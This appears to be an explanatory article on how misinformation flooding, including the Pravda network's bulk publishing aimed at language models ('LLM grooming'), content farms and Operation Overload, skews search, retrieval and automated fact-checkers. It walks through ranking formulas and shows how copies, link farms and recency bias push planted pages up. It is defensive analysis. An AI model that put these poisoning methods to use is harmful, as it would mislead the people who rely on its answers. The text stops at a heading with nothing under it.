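# Misinformation flooding and its effect on automated fact-checking and retrieval systems

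## How automated systems check a claim against the web

An automated fact-checker is a program that takes a claim, gathers evidence about it and returns a verdict such as "supported", "refuted" or "not enough evidence". Most current ones query a search engine or a stored collection of web pages, pick out a handful of results and have a language model judge the claim from those. Chatbots with web search do much the same when a user asks whether something is true. All of these systems depend on what other people have published, so they are vulnerable to flooding, which means publishing false or misleading content in such volume that it changes what people or machines find on a subject.

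Flooding is a bigger problem for a checker than a single false story. If a checker reads ten pages and one is wrong, the other nine can correct it, but flooding replaces those nine with more false pages. Flooding also differs from prompt injection, where someone hides instructions in a page that tell the language model what to answer. *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) treats the two as separate weaknesses of a checker. A page used for flooding looks like an ordinary report that something happened and needs no hidden instructions. The model understands the page correctly but goes wrong because the report is false.

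Suppose the small hospital in Dunmere, an invented town of nine thousand people, moved its maternity ward to the next city in March and kept everything else open. Five accurate web pages help show whether the hospital is open, including its list of visiting hours and a local newspaper's report on the maternity ward. Then somebody publishes forty-five pages reporting that the hospital closed in June. The pool share, which is the fraction of all available documents on a question that are false or planted, is now 90%. No checker reads all fifty pages. It bases its verdict on the ones it retrieves, and the exposure share is the fraction of those that are false or planted. The exposure share can be far higher or lower than the pool share.

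### Finding the pages

Nobody can check every claim, so fact-checking begins with choosing one. Chen, He and Li (2026), in *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants*, define check-worthy claims as those that attract public interest and can influence public behaviour. The Dunmere rumour qualifies because people who believe it may drive past an open emergency room. Volume already affects this step, though fairly harmlessly, because a rumour on forty-five sites looks more worth checking than a rumour on one.

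The claim then needs a place and a date. *AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) gives the example "unemployment is rising", which nobody can check without knowing where and when. "The hospital has closed" has the same problem. "The general hospital in Dunmere closed permanently in June" supplies both details, and it also keeps the closure of one ward from being mistaken for the closure of the whole hospital.

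A professional fact-checker may have already checked the claim. Many fact-checking organisations mark up their articles in a shared format called ClaimReview, and Google runs a search tool over the marked articles. Matching a new claim to an old check is difficult, particularly across languages, and *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (2026) cites a research contest devoted to that task. The search finds nothing for Dunmere, as it will for most small towns. Research systems often skip this search on purpose, because their test claims come from published fact-checks and finding the original article would give away the answer. Their scores therefore measure performance without an aid that a deployed product could use.

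The system next writes search queries. Schlichtkrull and colleagues built a simple checker that first searched for the claim's own verbs, nouns and adjectives, then used questions written by a language model as further queries. When they checked twenty claims by hand, the search results contained useful evidence for nine, and would have done so for sixteen with questions written by human annotators. Wording matters even more when someone has flooded the subject. The query "Dunmere hospital closed" matches the forty-five false pages almost word for word but matches the accurate pages poorly, because hardly anyone publishes an article to announce that a hospital is still open. "Dunmere hospital visiting hours" would have found the right page at once. Before the flooding, Dunmere was close to a data void, a subject with so little reliable material that a search returns whatever else people have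 published.

Retrieval is the step that selects a few pages from a large collection for a system to read. The ranker is the part of retrieval that puts pages in order. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) use the two common retrieval methods side by side in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* Sparse retrieval scores a passage by the words it shares with the query. Dense retrieval turns the query and passage into long lists of numbers, called embeddings, and compares them, so that "shut its doors" can match "closed". Their hybrid version merges the two rankings into at most forty candidates, and a second model rescores each candidate against the claim. The model that gives the verdict, which they call the judge, reads at most eight passages.

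Volume has its most obvious effect through that limit. Suppose the ranker scores all fifty Dunmere pages equally and draws eight at random. On average about seven will be false, and the chance that none will be accurate is roughly 40%. That chance is 72% for a checker that reads only three pages and 31% for one that reads ten. Real rankers instead favour pages that resemble the query, and many search engines also favour pages that other sites link to, so popularity counts as well as volume.

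The ranker mostly measures whether a page is on topic. La Barbera, Milanese and colleagues argue in *Beyond Binary Classification* that credibility and correctness are distinct qualities that a ranking has to account for separately. Many automated fact-checkers rely on others to assess these qualities. Braun, Rothermel and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *DEFAME* that their system relies on varied sources and on the search engine's own trustworthiness checks.

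Searching a larger collection can make fact-checking less accurate even when nobody has planted misinformation in it. Pavlíček and colleagues checked 293 claims twice with the same 9-billion-parameter model, first against tiny collections of passages drawn from the annotated evidence, then against the full collections, which include some twenty million Wikipedia passages. With a single hybrid search, accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points. The tiny collections made searching artificially easy, so the drop overstates how much accuracy a builder would lose by enlarging a realistic collection, but it does show how much accuracy depends on the evidence being easy to find.

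### Reading them and reaching a verdict

After retrieving pages, the system has to work out what each one implies for the claim. The simple checker built by Schlichtkrull and colleagues, for example, keeps three sentences of evidence, turns each into a question and answer, and labels each pair as supporting the claim, refuting it or irrelevant. A fixed rule then determines the verdict. The verdict is "supported" if all the relevant evidence supports the claim, "refuted" if all of it refutes the claim, "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking" if some supports it and some refutes it, and "not enough evidence" if none is relevant. The "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking" label also covers claims that are technically true but misleading.

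Under this rule, one supporting sentence is enough for a verdict of "supported" if no other sentence contradicts the claim. Three false sentences about Dunmere produce that verdict, and so would one false sentence with two irrelevant ones. A flood works by keeping the visiting hours out of the three sentences the rule considers, because that one accurate page would change the verdict to "conflicting".

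Newer systems give the evidence to a language model and ask for a judgement, which leaves open how much weight the model gives to agreement between sources. Agreement should count as corroboration only when the sources reached the claim independently, so forty-five copies of one invented story corroborate nothing. Few published designs include a check for independence. One exception comes from Chen and colleagues, who turned the public guidelines of the news agency AFP into instruction files that a model can consult while it works. One of the files explains how to judge whether sources are independent, but their experiments measured accuracy on ordinary claims and did not test that file against copied pages.

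The last step is to explain the verdict. DEFAME ends with a short summary and links to its evidence, and *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) describes a contest in which programs write the whole fact-checking article. According to research reviewed in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), professionals want an explanation to name its evidence and state what is uncertain or missing. The same paper cites an experiment in which readers who saw a convincing but wrong explanation did worse than readers who saw none. A flooded checker could easily produce such an explanation. Its report on Dunmere, for example, would include eight working links to pages that all report a closure.

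### One search or many questions

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers from retrieved pages and not from memory alone. The simplest RAG checkers search once and ask the model once. *AIC CTU@FEVER 8* (Ullrich and Drchal, 2025) describes one that won that year's main contest. The program splits the stored web pages into chunks of about 2,000 characters and finds the forty closest in meaning to the claim. It then keeps ten, giving closeness to the claim three times as much weight as difference from one another. The model reads these ten with their surrounding text, about 60,000 characters in all. In one reply, it writes questions and answers about the claim and rates each possible verdict from 1 to 5. The program returns the highest-rated verdict.

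Favoring sources that differ from one another reduces the number of word-for-word copies, which happens to help against flooding. But this method compares only the text, and two differently worded pages may still come from the same source. The model also receives all ten sources at once, so any tendency to side with the majority could affect its answer.

InFact, an entry in the previous year's contest, checks a claim in stages (Rothermel, Braun and colleagues, 2024, *INFACT*). It restates the claim using its author and date, then writes ten questions. For each question, it writes search queries and retrieves five results per query. Starting with the most similar result, it asks the model to answer the question from that page or reply that the page is not useful, and it stops at the first page that yields an answer. The model then gives a verdict based on the answers and adds a justification.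 With GPT-4o, this took about seven searches and cost $0.46 per claim.

The program answers each question from the top-ranked search result, without checking whether other pages agree. If a false page comes first for "When did Dunmere's hospital close?", the program never opens the second result. But a question about the hospital's visiting hours or current job openings moves away from the rumour's wording and leads to pages that whoever planted the story may not have thought of. The protection sub-questions offer therefore depends on how far they move from the claim.

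DEFAME, from the same group, also handles images and can repeat its search. The model plans what to look up, the program runs the searches and fetches the top three pages for each, and the model summarises what is useful, reasons about it and picks a verdict. If the verdict is "not enough information", the program goes back to planning, up to three rounds in all. This rule is sensible when evidence is thin, but a flooded subject appears to have plenty. Three pages reporting the Dunmere closure are enough for a confident "supported", so the second round, which might have found the hospital's own site, never starts.

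Studies disagree on whether extra rounds of searching improve accuracy enough to justify the added computation. When Braun and colleagues restricted DEFAME to a single round, its accuracy fell from 59.2% to 47.7% on one set of claims and from 69.7% to 63.3% on another. Pavlíček and colleagues compared several ways of searching repeatedly and found no consistent gain over a single search, although the repeated searches used two to nine times as many model calls. In their small collections, the judge nearly always had the evidence already. Of 34 claims that the system wrongly marked as lacking evidence, the judge had complete evidence for 33. It gave no verdict on 15 of these, and an automatic check on its reply overturned its verdict on the other 18. More searching cannot fix these errors. It might have helped with the full collections, but none of the methods recovered the accuracy lost there.

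A chatbot with web search goes through the same steps with fewer rules. The user's question supplies the claim, and the model decides whether to search, what to search for, and when to stop and answer. It does not have to choose from a fixed set of verdicts or look for opposing evidence. *OpenFC* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar setup, giving language models one tool to search and another to read a page, with a limit of thirty uses per claim. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, used the tools 2.3 times on average and got 50.6% of verdicts right across six sets of claims. After training for fact-checking, the same model used them nine times and got 70.4% right. More tool use alone does not explain the gain, since another model used them seventeen times and got only 60.5% right. Still, a system that stops after two uses has retrieved little beyond the top search results.

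### AVeriTeC and the current scores

Researchers mostly compare these systems on AVeriTeC, a dataset that Schlichtkrull and colleagues published in 2023. It holds 4,568 real claims that 50 fact-checking organisations had investigated. For each claim, annotators wrote questions, answered them from web pages and chose one of the four verdicts. Systems can search the live web or a stored collection of roughly a thousand pages per claim, which includes the pages the annotators used. The other pages are mostly results of related searches, so the test measures how well a system picks the right page out of irrelevant ones. The collection was not deliberately filled with false pages, so it does not test how systems handle a flood of them.

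Published results use two measures. Accuracy is the share of verdicts that are right, while the AVeriTeC score credits a right verdict only if the system's evidence also matches the annotators' well enough. The 2024 AVeriTeC contest drew 21 entries, according to Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues (2024) in *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task*, and InFact won with a score of 63%. Ullrich and Drchal won in 2025 with 33.17%, but the two scores are not directly comparable. Akhtar, Aly and colleagues (2025) explain in *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* that the second contest had new claims and a new method of comparing evidence, and that it limited entrants to open models on one graphics card, with a minute per claim.

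The highest accuracy published so far appears to be 77.0%, which Wang and colleagues measured for GPT-5.4 with its built-in web search on the 500 development claims. Chen and colleagues reached 76.9% on nearly the same claims, using the stored pages and a cheaper model. For comparison, a program that always answered "refuted" would score 61%, because that share of the claims is false. Systems do much worse on the rarer verdicts. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* notes that no system in the 2025 contest scored above 0.1 on claims whose correct label was "not enough evidence" or "conflicting evidence". Those labels matter for flooding because a careful checker that found only copies of one story about Dunmere should abstain, meaning decline to give a verdict when the evidence is too thin or too dependent on one source.

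The development claims also date from 2020, so a recent model may have learned about them in training. When Rothermel and colleagues ran InFact without any retrieved evidence, leaving GPT-4o to answer its own questions from its training alone, accuracy dropped only from 72.4% to 71.0%. Retrieval made a much larger difference for newer claims. Braun and colleagues collected 300 claims from fact-checks that appeared after GPT-4o's training data ended. The model got 35.2% of them right alone and 69.7% with DEFAME's searches. The Dunmere claim is also recent. A model's training data won't show whether a small hospital closed last June, so the verdict depends almost entirely on the pages the search returns.

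## Who floods the web and the fact-checkers, and with how much

The forty-five false pages about Dunmere are few compared with what professional operations publish. The largest documented operation, a group of Russian websites called the Pravda network, publishes about 18,000 articles a day. Other groups invent news reports, run machine-written sites for advertising money or send false claims straight to fact-checkers. A checker can cope with a thousand copies of an old story if it recognises them as copies, but a thousand new stories are harder because somebody has to investigate each one.

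### The Pravda network

In February 2024 VIGINUM, a French agency that tracks foreign interference online, exposed the network in a report called *Portal Kombat*, now also a name for the network itself. The agency found 193 sites in three groups. The oldest group has 147 sites, the first dating from 2013, and carries local news for places in Russia and Ukraine. Another 41 sites appeared in 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, and are aimed at Russian speakers in Ukraine. The remaining five began publishing in June 2023 for readers in Western countries that supported Ukraine. Their web addresses contained "pravda", the Russian word for truth, and most later research has focused on these five sites and their successors.

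The sites do no reporting of their own. Software copies posts from Telegram channels, Russian news agencies and official websites, then translates them, with mistakes such as calling the French minister Catherine Colonna "The Column". In *Russia's Pravda network in numbers*, the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) ranked the sources of 3.7 million articles in April 2025. The news agency TASS came first with 136,000 articles, while the most-copied Telegram channel had 53,600. The ranking understates Telegram's share, which is spread across a great many channels, few of them large. Telegram supplies up to 75% of the material, according to CEDMO, a Central European research network.

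In the second part of its report, VIGINUM traced the sites to TigerWeb, a web-development company in Russian-occupied Crimea. The company may have been working for a client, but the agency could not tell who. The European Union imposed sanctions on TigerWeb and its founder in July 2025.

By then the network had grown far beyond five sites. EDMO reported that it expanded within weeks of the French exposure (*Russian disinformation network Pravda grew bigger in the EU*). By early 2025, the American Sunlight Project, a US group that studies disinformation, had found 182 web addresses, but many redirected to others, leaving 97 separate sites (*A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops*, 2025). The latest count is 88 sites in 47 languages (Nelly P., *Introducing our new Pravda network dataset*, 2026). These figures are consistent with VIGINUM's 193, which included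 the older local sites.

### Counting the articles

The most widely quoted figure for the network's output is 3.6 million articles a year. To get it, the American Sunlight Project picked ten of the 97 sites at random and counted what each published over 48 hours in January or February 2025. The average was 213.4 articles. Scaled up to the whole network, that came to 20,273 articles every 48 hours, or a little over 3.6 million a year. (The multiplication fits 95 sites and not 97, a slip that makes little difference.)

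Ten sites is a small sample when the sites differ so much. The Guinea-Bissau site published three articles, while the Serbian-language site published 1,112, more than half the total for all ten. If the sample had missed the Serbian site, the same method would have given about two million articles a year. But the sample also left out some of the busiest sites. The site aimed at the United States published 3,474 articles in 48 hours, more than the ten sampled sites together. The researchers therefore called their figure a likely underestimate, and the American Sunlight Project announced it only as "at least 3 million".

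News coverage then presented this rate as a total. Axios reported in *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) that the network had published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, a year the researchers had not measured.

The Finnish company CheckFirst produced a better count in autumn 2026 by going back through the archives of every site, recovering articles it had missed and removing likely duplicates. Nelly P. reports 15,046,455 articles between June 2023 and 28 October 2026, including 6.8 million in 2025 and 5.2 million so far in 2026. That leaves about three million for 2023 and 2024 combined, so the network cannot have published 3.6 million in 2024 alone unless the new collection still has large gaps. For 2025, the American Sunlight Project's estimate was too low by almost half.

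The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, put the network's output at up to 23,000 articles a day in May 2025. CheckFirst's new data show a peak of 28,497 on 15 May. ISD's *Link by link* (2025) gives a total of 5.8 million articles by November 2025, while the rebuilt archive implies about nine million by then if the network published at an even pace through the year. Articles missing from the older data probably explain much of the gap in the daily figures, and they would also explain ISD's lower total.

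| Source | What it covers | Period | Articles a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIGINUM | Every article on the first five sites | June to September 2023 | about 1,700 |
| American Sunlight Project | Ten of 97 sites for 48 hours, scaled up | January and February 2025 | about 10,100 |
| Institute for Strategic Dialogue | Highest daily output | May 2025 | up to 23,000 |
| Nelly P. | Rebuilt archive of the whole network | 2025 | about 18,600 on average |
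| Nelly P. | Rebuilt archive of the whole network | January to October 2026 | about 17,300 on average |

Output therefore grew roughly tenfold between 2023 and 2025 and has since levelled off. The archive keeps growing because old articles stay online.

These are counts of articles, and nobody seems to have measured what fraction of the fifteen million is untrue. Much of the copied material is slanted war coverage, and some is ordinary news. A single Telegram post can appear on dozens of sites in as many languages.

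The total is also a poor guide to the network's share of the pages available on any one question. The American Sunlight Project looked at 100 articles that the US site published on 30 January 2025 and found that twenty were about the previous day's air accident in Washington. Newsrooms across the US were covering the accident, so the network's share of the pages about it must have been tiny. Twenty articles about a village council in Moldova, by contrast, might be most of what exists on the subject. DFRLab also found that the network's output surges around elections and other large news events, when it competes with the most coverage from other publishers.

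### Few readers, many links

Few people read the sites directly. VIGINUM estimated that the first five averaged about 31,000 visits each in November 2023, and some of the newer ones had far fewer. The US site had 955 visits in December 2024, lasting 29 seconds on average, according to the American Sunlight Project. At its January 2025 publishing rate, the site would produce more than fifty articles for every visit. The network's Telegram channels had a median of eight followers.

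The Pravda network's pages reach people indirectly, through other sites that link to them. In *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025), DFRLab found 1,907 links to the network on 1,672 Wikipedia pages in 44 languages. About four-fifths were in the Russian and Ukrainian editions, and only 133 were in English. Most led to the network's older sites, especially one with local news from Crimea, and many were cited as sources in biographies or timelines of the war.

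DFRLab saw signs of a deliberate strategy in these patterns, partly because biographies in several languages cited the same material. Ordinary editing could also produce that overlap, since people who translate a Wikipedia article often carry over its references. The timing looks suspicious in one case. VIGINUM noticed that someone created a French article about a naval operation in the Red Sea on 22 December 2023, and that another user added two pages from the network as sources the next day. But that user may simply have found the pages in a search.

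Journalists and bloggers also link to the network. ISD identified 919 outside sites that linked to it between July 2024 and July 2025, and examined one page from each of the 303 that published in English. On 81% of those pages, the writer treated the linked article as a credible source. On another 11%, the writer mentioned only that it was Russian, and on 3%, the writer explained that it came from an influence operation. Most of the sites published commentary, but The Atlantic, Politico and Forbes also linked to the network as if it were reliable.

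This is worse for an automated checker than the direct traffic, because its developers can block 88 known sites but have no such reason to block Politico. If a respectable page repeats a claim that came only from the network, the page looks like a second, independent report.

On X, by contrast, many of the people citing the network's pages were trying to debunk them. DFRLab found that about 110 of 153 Community Notes (corrections that users attach to posts) with links to the network offered evidence against a claim.

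### What the operators want

Researchers can count the articles but have to infer their purpose. In 2024 VIGINUM thought the main aim was to present the war favourably and denigrate Ukraine. A year later the American Sunlight Project argued that the articles were meant mostly for software. It coined the term "LLM grooming" for publishing content in bulk so that language models train on it or retrieve it when answering.

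The group bases its case on how poorly the sites serve human readers. They have no search function, the scrolling often fails, and the operators don't appear to be trying to attract an audience, although Russian propagandists spend heavily on audiences elsewhere. The "pravda" addresses also date from 2023, just after ChatGPT's release. The researchers named two further motives that could operate at the same time. The operators may want to saturate the web so that other sites quote them, or to show people the same story in several places, because repetition makes a claim feel truer.

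The argument from timing is weak. VIGINUM found that the same developer had registered 25 sites in one day in December 2013, less than three minutes apart, and another 30 within a few minutes in November 2018. He was already using automation to create sites in bulk nine years before ChatGPT. The broken scrolling is also inconclusive, because a contractor might neglect the sites in the same way if the client paid for volume and never looked at the result.

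By April 2026 DFRLab was more confident. Its *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) describes the network as "almost certainly intended" to shape the answers of language models. The new evidence came from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use to train models. The archive held about 40,000 of the network's English pages by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. The pages are therefore getting into training archives, but so would those of any large site that crawlers can read, whatever its owner intended. Whether the pages then change a model's answers is a separate dispute.

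Baker and Bengani (2026), in *Russia's Wiki Warfare Tries to Distort Reality, Documents Show*, reviewed 73 leaked files from a different operator, the Social Design Agency, a Moscow contractor under US, British and EU sanctions. One planning paper on Germany reports 200,000 finished web pages and sets monthly targets, including editing 100 articles for search engines and using edited articles to "train" six AI platforms. Another proposes a copy of Wikipedia for Armenia with Russia-friendly material in its most-read pages. The Germany paper does not name its websites, so outsiders cannot check the 200,000 figure, and a contractor has reasons to exaggerate. The paper is still much better evidence of intention than a broken scroll bar. At least one Russian operator wants to influence chatbots, which makes the same aim more plausible for the Pravda network without proving it.

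A third operation, Storm-1516, invents its stories. It has used fake news sites and doctored videos against election campaigns in Germany and has also operated in France and the United States. In November 2026, hackers published files from the computers of John Mark Dougan, an American in Russia who works for it. Bernhard (2026) reports in *Dein Kampf ist an der Informationsfront* that the files include a working simulation of a program Dougan developed to distribute false articles in bulk with the help of AI. Bernhard's newsroom, the German investigative outlet CORRECTIV, spot-checked the files and compared them with other data where it could. Invented stories on purpose-built sites have no earlier source for a checker to find, whereas a checker may be able to trace stories from the Pravda network, which copies other people's posts.

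### Content farms

Many of the people who fill the web with machine-written text want advertising revenue and have no political aim. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, keeps a running count of AI-written news sites in *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation*. It listed 49 in May 2023, 1,271 in May 2025 and 2,089 in October 2025. NewsGuard counts a site if it publishes a substantial amount of AI-written material with little human oversight and without clearly disclosing this to readers. The count is a minimum, because it includes only sites that NewsGuard's staff have found and examined.

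Estimates of how much of the web is AI-written depend on how much AI text a page must contain to count. Ahrefs, which sells search marketing tools, ran a detector over 900,000 new web pages from April 2025, one per site. Its report, *74% of New Webpages Include AI Content* (2025), found some AI text on 74% of them, but only 2.5% appeared to be entirely machine-written. The marketing firm Graphite took 65,000 English articles from Common Crawl and classed an article as AI-written if a detector attributed more than half its text to a machine. *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans* (2025) puts that share at about half since late 2024, with little growth. The two results are compatible because a human article with one generated paragraph would count as including AI text for Ahrefs but not as AI-written for Graphite. Both rely on detectors that make mistakes. Graphite's flagged about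 4% of articles from before ChatGPT's release, when very few people were publishing machine-written articles.

None of these figures measures falsehood, since an AI-written page about visiting hours may be accurate and a person can write a false one. Farms matter to a checker because they rewrite whatever is attracting attention. A farm that picked up the Dunmere story would report the closure in new wording, perhaps with an invented quotation from a nurse. Ullrich and Drchal's checker would be less likely to drop this version than a word-for-word copy. Forty-five pages from one operator could become a hundred from several, and the additional publishers would have no connection to the first except that they copied it.

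### Operation Overload

Some operators contact fact-checkers directly instead of targeting search engines. CheckFirst and the research organisation Reset Tech described one such campaign in *Operation Overload* (2024). Accounts on X post a fabricated video or screenshot, often with the logo of a real news organisation, and other accounts then ask journalists to verify it. The operators also send these requests by email. The researchers counted more than 800 targeted organisations.

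The operation has since accelerated. In a 2025 follow-up, the researchers reported 230 distinct pieces of fake content between July 2023 and June 2024, then 587 between September 2024 and May 2025, most of them made with AI tools. The monthly rate more than tripled. The researchers also estimated that the operators had sent up to 170,000 emails to about 240 recipients since September 2024, or two or three a day each.

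Fact-checkers find some claims through tips from readers, and these requests look like tips. Checking a fabricated video can take hours, and publishing the result may introduce the fake to people who would never have seen it. But if fact-checkers ignore the requests, they may miss a fake that is actually spreading.

Automated systems that help choose which claims to check have the same problem. A hundred messages about one video look like public interest even when one operator sent them all. The fakes also tend to concern wars, elections and public figures, so a program that judges only the text of a claim will give them high priority.

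Even a good filter can fail under enough load. Suppose a fact-checking desk can investigate ten claims a day and receives forty, of which eight matter. Its software passes on 90% of the important claims and 10% of the others. The queue then holds about ten claims, seven of them important, and the desk can check nearly all of them. If someone then sends 400 planted claims a day and the software rejects 90% of them, the queue grows to about fifty. Staff who pick ten at random will reach only one or two of the important claims, although the software is as accurate as before. Planted claims designed to look important would do more damage.

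### Matching new claims to old checks

Matching new claims to old fact-checks should relieve some of the pressure. Once a fact-checker has dealt with the Dunmere closure, a program could answer the next forty-four versions without another investigation. This is the best defence against an operator that mostly copies, provided that it works across languages, because a Pravda article can appear in dozens of them while the fact-check may exist in only one.

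Peng, Moro and colleagues (2025) ran a contest, *SemEval-2025 Task 7*, in which programs had to match social media posts to fact-checks in a large multilingual collection. The score was the share of posts for which a correct fact-check appeared among the program's first ten suggestions. The best score was about 96% when the post and the fact-check were in the same language, and about 86% when the languages could differ.

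An 86% success rate is good for a person looking for earlier work, but a system with that rate would still miss part of a flood. If a false story circulated in all 47 of the Pravda network's languages and the system had the same 14% chance of missing each version, it would miss six or seven on average. The misses would probably cluster in languages with little training data, which may also have few local fact-checkers to notice them.

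The contest was easier than the real task in two ways. A program got full credit even if it ranked the right fact-check tenth, which would leave a person or another model to pick it out of the list. Every test post also had a matching fact-check, whereas a deployed system must be able to recognise when none exists, because the nearest old check may concern a different claim. For Dunmere, the nearest might be an article confirming that the hospital had closed its maternity ward. A program that accepted this article as a match would mark the false claim "supported" because of an accurate fact-check, even without any of the forty-five planted pages.

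Matching claims to existing fact-checks also doesn't help with a claim that nobody has checked yet. Operation Overload and Storm-1516 keep producing new claims, and the checker has to go back to searching the web for each one.

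## How false pages reach the top of the search results

A web search's ranker selects pages by comparing words, comparing meanings, counting links or using a language model. Large search engines combine several of these methods. None of them checks whether a page is true. Most also score each page separately, which helps copies. If one false page about the Dunmere hospital outranks the list of visiting hours, its forty-four near-copies will probably outrank the list too, and they can take up all eight results that the checker reads.

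### Matching words

BM25, a formula from the 1990s, is still the standard way to rank pages by the words they share with a query. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?*, give it in this form:

$$\text{score}(q,d)=\sum_{w\in q}\log\frac{N-\text{df}(w)+0.5}{\text{df}(w)+0.5}\cdot\frac{(k_1+1)\,\text{tf}(w,d)}{k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|d|}{\text{avgdl}}\right)+\text{tf}(w,d)}$$

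Each word *w* in the query *q* adds to the score of page *d*. The logarithm measures how rare the word is, where *N* is the number of pages in the collection and df(*w*) is the number that contain the word. A word found on very few pages adds a lot to the score, while one found on half of them adds nothing. The other fraction depends on tf(*w*, *d*), the number of times the word occurs on the page. Each further occurrence raises the score by less, and the constant *k*₁ sets how quickly the gain levels off. The denominator also compares the page's length, |*d*|, with the average length, avgdl, so that a long page doesn't score higher merely because it contains more words. The constant *b* sets how much length matters.

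With common settings (1.2 for *k*₁ and 0.75 for *b*), a word that occurs once on a page of average length adds its rarity weight to the page's score. Ten occurrences add 1.96 times that weight, and further repetition can never raise this above 2.2 times. Repeating a word on one page therefore raises that page's score little, but a second page containing the word gets a full score of its own.

Suppose a collection of a million pages includes 50 with the word "Dunmere", 20,000 with "hospital" and 50,000 with "closed". The rarity weights are then about 9.9, 3.9 and 2.9. For the query "Dunmere hospital closed", a false page of average length that has each word once scores 16.7. The list of visiting hours lacks "closed" and scores 13.8. An accurate page reporting that "Dunmere hospital has not closed" would also score 16.7, because BM25 counts only the words in the query and "not" isn't one of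 them. The flood lowers the weight of "Dunmere", which was 12.1 when only five pages contained it, but this reduces the scores of true and false pages alike.

BM25 favours pages worded like the query, so its results depend on who writes the query. Huang, Chen and their co-authors had a language model rewrite eight collections of human-written text, then searched the originals and rewrites together. With human queries, BM25 ranked the human versions higher in all eight. When GPT-4 rephrased the queries, that preference shrank in every collection and almost vanished in most. Automated fact-checkers often have a language model write their queries, so they probably lose most of whatever protection human-written queries give against machine-written pages.

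### Comparing meanings

An embedding ranker multiplies the query's list of numbers by the page's, entry by entry, and adds up the results:

$$s(q,d)=\langle h_q(q),\,h_d(d)\rangle$$

Here *h*<sub>q</sub> and *h*<sub>d</sub> are the neural networks that produce the lists for queries and pages. Many of these rankers are trained on MS MARCO, a large Microsoft collection of real search questions and passages, in which people marked the passages that answer each question. Training raises the scores of the marked passages and lowers those of others. The score therefore estimates whether a person would have marked the page as relevant. A false article about the hospital's closure is still relevant to the question of whether it closed.

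Training also teaches these rankers to prefer some pages regardless of the query. *Do Neural Retrievers Prefer Certain Documents?* (Valentini, Altszyler and Fajcik, 2026) found this bias in three leading embedding models. The annotated data favoured comprehensive, self-contained summaries of mainstream topics, while niche, fragmentary or highly technical pages often went unjudged. The models then ranked these neglected kinds of page lower even when they were relevant. The effect was weaker and less consistent in BM25. This bias puts the best evidence in the Dunmere case, a bare list of visiting hours, at a disadvantage against the false pages, which are complete news stories.

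Some embedding rankers can rank a page without the answer above one that has it. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) tested how superficial features such as length affect a page's score. When a page without the answer had several of these features, even the best models ranked the page with the answer higher less than 10% of the time. The researchers built those pages to defeat the models, so the figure doesn't describe ordinary searches.

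### Counting links

A publisher controls the words on a page but has less control over who links to it. Larry Page and Sergey Brin, the founders of Google, used this in 1998 to estimate a page's importance. Their formula, PageRank, is

$$PR(p)=\frac{1-d}{N}+d\sum_{u\to p}\frac{PR(u)}{L(u)}$$

The sum covers every page *u* that links to page *p*. *L*(*u*) is the number of links on *u*, so each page divides its rank equally among the pages it links to. *N* is the number of pages on the web, and *d* is usually 0.85. A page's PageRank is the share of time that a reader would spend on it if they followed a random link 85% of the time and otherwise jumped to a random page.

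The weakness is in the first term, which gives every page a little rank even if nothing links to it. Link farms, groups of pages published mainly to link to a chosen site, collected these small amounts and passed them to that site. Under the formula, forty-five pages that nobody links to can lift a single page to about six times the average rank if they link only to it. In 2004 researchers proposed TrustRank, which starts from hand-picked reliable sites, and in 2012 Google introduced Penguin, an update that demoted sites with artificial links.

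Link farms still sometimes work. A 2023 study by Williams and Carley, cited in *Algorithmically Curated Lies* (Kuznetsova, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2024), found evidence that a network of low-quality websites had raised the ranking of pro-Kremlin pseudo think tanks in Google's results.

A single link from a popular page can raise a page's rank more than a whole link farm can. A newspaper page with a thousand times the average rank and a hundred links would pass on about 8.5 times the average rank to each page it links to. This makes it more serious that Politico, The Atlantic and hundreds of other sites have linked to the Pravda network. The original formula also counts a link the same whether the linking page criticizes or endorses the other page, although websites can now tag a link so that search engines ignore it.

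Of these signals, links are still the closest to measuring reliability, at least when they come from independent publishers. The town council and the regional health service probably link to Dunmere's real hospital site, while the forty-five false pages may have links only from one another.

### Asking a language model

Language models are too slow to rank the whole web, so a faster method first selects some candidates. The model then receives the query with a list of passages and ranks them by relevance. It can interpret negations such as "not closed" correctly, and it may rank a page lower if the page looks like spam or contradicts what the model learned in training. However, its training doesn't cover a recent event in a small town, so a false page about one wouldn't contradict anything it learned.

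These rankings also depend on factors that have little to do with relevance, such as the order in which the model receives the passages. *LLM-based Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias* (2026) describes the usual remedy, which is to run the ranking with several different orders and combine the results. This takes more computation and doesn't address the problem of copies.

A newer date can also raise a page's rank when a language model orders the results. *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* (2025) reports an experiment that changed only the dates on passages. All seven models tested, including GPT-4o, moved passages with newer dates up, in one case by 95 places. The average publication year of the top ten results moved forward by up to 4.8 years. The effect was smaller in larger models, and all seven are now old, so current models may do better. This bias would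 help a flood because false pages often appear after the accurate ones. In Dunmere, the newspaper reported on the maternity ward in March, and the invented closure is dated June.

### When synthetic pages outnumber real ones

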